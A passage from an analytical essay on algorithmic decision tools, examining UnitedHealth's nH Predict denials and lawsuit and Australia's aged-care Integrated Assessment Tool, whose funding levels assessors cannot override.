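The success rate of appeals can't show what share of all denials were wrong. If physicians deny cover to 10,000 patients and 0.2% of them appeal, a 90% success rate means that 18 of 20 appeals succeed. Nobody has re-examined the other 9,980 denials, so even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

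People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% would overstate the share of all denials that would be reversed if appealed. But the sickest patients, and those without relatives to help, may be the least able to appeal. An appeal can also succeed because the facility sends records that the first physician never had.

High reversal rates aren't unique to this tool. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded, so at least 300,000 denials were reversed. That is a serious finding about the insurers' reviews, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any algorithm.

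Independent physicians could learn more by reviewing a random sample of stays, including those that ended without a denial. A sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

### The Senate investigation

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on Medicare Advantage insurers. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite the report as showing that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022.

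naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth in July 2019, so the timing fits the plaintiffs' account. But the company changed its whole review process when it brought in naviHealth, and the tool was only one part of that. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals, where the company says it doesn't use nH Predict. The 1% target can't have contributed, because it dates from 2023. Unless there were earlier targets that haven't come to light, the 3% target can account for the last year of the rise at most.

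The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* mentions a peer-reviewed study that found nH Predict reduced post-acute coverage by 13%. The lost coverage could have been for days of care that patients needed, days they didn't need, or both.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Potter reports that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, which began in November 2023, and is seeking to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict.

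In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth promises in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about care, and the plaintiffs say the company used software instead. The court won't rule on whether any patient was medically entitled to more days, so a victory for the plaintiffs would show that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who decides but wouldn't show that the predictions were wrong.

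The most useful evidence may come from personnel files. In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on the tool's goals and on its internal AI review board, but not the tool's data or source code.

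The public has seen little of this material. UnitedHealth had given the plaintiffs more than 5,500 documents by February 2026, before the order, and the parties wanted to keep some court filings sealed (*Joint Motion to Continue Sealing*, 2026). The documents that STAT obtained in 2023 remain the main public evidence of the target.

The two sides also dispute damages. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure of damages is how much members overpaid for plans that didn't provide the promised review. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

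In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court told the parties to propose extensions (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

UnitedHealth audited its medical policies and found minor problems with how it develops them. But Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the audit did not evaluate how staff apply the criteria. naviHealth's records could help show whether the target influenced staff. If, after the target tightened from 3% to 1%, many more stays ended on exactly the predicted day and patients were no healthier than before, the target would be the most likely reason.

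## Aged care in Australia: assessors who cannot override

naviHealth's case managers could approve extra days in a nursing home, at some risk to their performance figures. Aged care assessors in Australia don't have even that choice. Since 1 November 2025, software has set the level of ongoing home support for each older person, and the assessor must accept the result, even if it seems clinically wrong.

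The software is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The government pays outside organisations to assess people with the tool, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the national audit office (ANAO) page *Aged care single assessment system*.

### From interview to funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person, records details of their health, mobility and circumstances, and, where relevant, uses one or more of eleven standard clinical tests. According to internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the software uses the answers to assess first what the person can do, then how well their needs are already met, and finally any "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of similar people. The result is a level of Support at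 Home (the main home care programme), a place in a more basic programme, or no ongoing support.

Support at Home has eight ongoing levels, which were worth between about A$11,000 and A$78,000 a year when the program began. Level 3 was worth about A$22,000 and level 4 about A$30,000, so someone placed at level 3 who should have been at level 4 would lose about A$8,000 a year. If a care worker costs A$100 an hour, they would lose roughly an hour and a half of help a week. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority for receiving support.

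The law still gives the decision to a person, an "assessment delegate", who must follow the criteria in the Aged Care Rules. In practice, the delegate approves the level that the software has calculated.

### How the power to override ended

The department trialled the IAT's questions on 22,002 people over three months from April 2023. It planned to run the new classification system alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data, thought such a period prudent but did not examine whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

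Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that assessors were promised an override in early guidance, but the government removed it before the tool went live. The department's papers show a slightly different sequence. The override button stayed, but a new edition of the assessors' manual, planned for release on 31 October 2025, limited its use to short-term help, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. For instance, assessors could no longer use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4.

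An assessor who presses the button has to give a reason. The department also said it would monitor overrides. If any broke the new guidance, it would raise them with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" about this at first.

The department's legal reason for the change was that the Aged Care Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and don't let assessors choose a different one. The policy reason for writing the rules that way was that people with similar needs should get similar funding. The department has also pointed out that money for aged care is limited.

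A ban on overrides supports equal treatment, but it also prevents every justified increase. Suppose overrides are allowed and two assessors each see 100 people with the same mix of needs. If one moves 30 of them from level 3 to level 4 and the other moves five, 25 more of the first assessor's clients get an extra A$8,000 a year because of who assessed them. Instead of banning overrides, the department could have compared assessors' override rates and reviewed the files of those who raised levels most often. European banks must similarly analyse overrides of their ratings according to who was responsible for them.

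A fixed formula also treats people equally only if assessors record answers in the same way. Egan (2026), in *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned*, interviewed two former assessors who described cut corners, poor training and unrealistic workloads. Two people are a small sample, but assessments by phone or online are an obvious source of inconsistency. An assessor on the phone cannot see someone struggle on the stairs and has to rely on the person's own account.

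There don't seem to be any public figures on how often assessors changed the software's results before November 2025, or in which direction. The department could probably produce a rough estimate by running the present algorithm on the answers from the more than 200,000 assessments done in 2024–25, when people still decided the level of funding. The comparison would be imperfect because the old home care packages had four levels rather than eight.

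### How well the formula works

In draft answers to likely questions about the loss of clinical judgement, officials said the algorithm was built on the 22,000 trial assessments. Because those assessments were used to build the algorithm, they can't also serve as an independent test of it. Liao reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, nobody had trialled the algorithm itself before its launch.

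The trial also collected little data on some measures. Fewer than 3% of the assessments included the scales for incontinence or depression, so each of those scales had fewer than about 660 results. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for using them. Assessors also rarely used the memory and cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

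Each of the eleven clinical tests also has its own error rate, and the errors compound, according to an expert article in Aged Care Insite. If every test were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, someone who took three would have a 14% chance of at least one error, and someone who took all eleven would have a 43% chance. Few people take all eleven, and many errors would be too small to change the level. The article warns that the algorithm may systematically give people less than experts would, but acknowledges that no studies show how well the algorithm's results predict the services people need.

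### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the tool in April 2026 and published a report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how the answers led to a result.

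The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that automated the recovery of welfare debts. One was to provide plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

In its reply, the department cited the 2023 trial and the assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman welcomed the information about the algorithm that the department had published on 6 October, but wasn't sure outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

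The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

The finding of unreasonable administration is about procedure. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, had warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (April 2026) that an inquiry limited to complaints would miss the main problem, the algorithm itself.

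### Requests for review

Requests for review are the closest thing to a public measure of disagreement. According to Liao, the department received 989 between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, which is about a tenfold increase per month. Worse decisions or the publicity could have caused the increase. Some people may also have needed a formal review because assessors could no longer change the level during the assessment.

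The department had finalised 606 of the requests. It upheld 92 of the original decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those it ruled on. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. As with the appeals against UnitedHealth, we can't infer from the 59% what share of all decisions were wrong. If the department still completes about 200,000 assessments a year, fewer than one person in 100 asked for a review.

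A review may also be unable to correct some errors. People have 28 days to ask for one, but if the reviewers have to apply the same rules, they can change a level only when an answer was wrong or incomplete. If a man's record wrongly said he could shower alone, they could correct it, but they could not help him if every answer was right and the formula gave too little weight to his dementia.

### Changing the answers

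Assessors can still influence the result through what they enter. The department relies on this, since it says assessors use clinical judgement to complete the questionnaire. Delegates can also request a correction within 42 days if they find an error in an assessment.

There is no direct evidence that assessors change answers to obtain a particular level, the way loan officers changed income figures. But the ban on overrides leaves them no other way to act on their disagreement. An assessor who thinks level 3 is too low might record that a woman "needs help" with dressing when she only "needs some prompting". Assessors don't earn a bonus for a higher level, so most such changes would probably be attempts to help. They would still make treatment less equal, because the extra money would go to people whose assessors were willing to change the answers.

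The secrecy of the formula made it harder for assessors to adjust their answers accurately to reach a particular level. In October 2025, an official noted that the Rules set out the first two steps but not the equations for the compounding factors. Publishing more of the formula would make results easier to check, but it would also make this kind of adjustment easier. The department could look for signs of it by checking whether unusually many people land just above the boundary between two levels, and whether corrections nearly always raise the level.

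### The review planned for January 2027

The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. This may be the process for complex cases that the department mentioned to the Ombudsman. Liao says that process is for people whose funding doesn't seem to match their needs. Assessors can change the information they enter, but the software still sets the level. If the January route works the same way, it won't let assessors override the software.

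The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the plan "a sensible approach" but said several details needed clarification, including how people could appeal. It also wants independent advocates to take part. Who can start a review matters because older people may not know what level they should have received, and assessors, who might know, are busy and work for organisations whose contracts the department manages.

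The word "exceptional" could exclude even more people. Suppose the software sets the level too low for 1,000 people. Assessors notice 500 of these errors but consider only 100 of the cases exceptional. They find time to refer 60, and the people deciding approve 40. The route would then correct 4% of the errors, and 400 of the 500 that assessors noticed would go uncorrected because the cases looked ordinary. Systematic errors are especially likely to be excluded this way, because if the formula underrates everyone with a common form of dementia, none of those cases is an exception.

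The government can also address such a fault for a whole group at once. In June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for everyone with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly understated how urgently they needed help. They don't each have to prove that their case is unusual, but people with less well-known conditions, or without a charity to campaign for them, may wait longer for a similar fix.

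### A ban compared with an unused power

For the older person, a ban on overrides may differ little from a right to override that staff almost never use. Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of their software's results. At that rate, staff reviewing 1,000 cases with 100 errors would make about six overrides. Even if all six were right, about 94 errors would remain, compared with 100 under a ban.

The ban on overrides makes it clearer who is responsible. A ministry that allows overrides can blame a bad result on the employee who accepted it. In Australia, the government wrote the rule that requires acceptance, so critics have addressed their complaints to the government. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports that the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister, Sam Rae, in parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo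 aged care'". Rae's defence made this less clear. He said that assessors "still play a critical role" because they use their judgement to complete the assessment (HelloCare, 2026), which readers could easily take to mean that assessors have a say in the level.

The ban on overrides also deprives the department of information. When staff can override, even a few recorded reasons may reveal a fault in the tool. The department could recover much of this information by asking assessors to record the level they would have chosen, with no effect on the person's funding. Doing this for a random 1% of the 200,000 assessments a year would produce 2,000 comparisons, enough to show how often assessors disagree with the tool and whether they usually want a higher or lower level. The results would be useful to the independent review of the algorithms, which the government has promised to publish in the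 first half of 2027.

The ban on overrides is stricter than the missing release option in the American detention software, because immigration officers could still release people against the recommendation. It is also more visible, which may be why it has met so much organised opposition. Anne Ruston, an opposition senator, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change a result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. The bill passed the Senate, but the government then moved to shut down debate on it, according to Aged Care Insite. In November 2026, a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

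The bill would give assessors the power to override, while the Ombudsman would give it to delegates. Under the Ombudsman's version, an assessor who had met the older person would presumably have to persuade a delegate who hadn't, which is close to requiring supervisor approval. Under either version, the department could keep the reason prompt and keep monitoring overrides through its contracts. An organisation that wants its contract renewed might then discourage its staff from overriding even where the law allowed it, as some managers did in Polish job centres.
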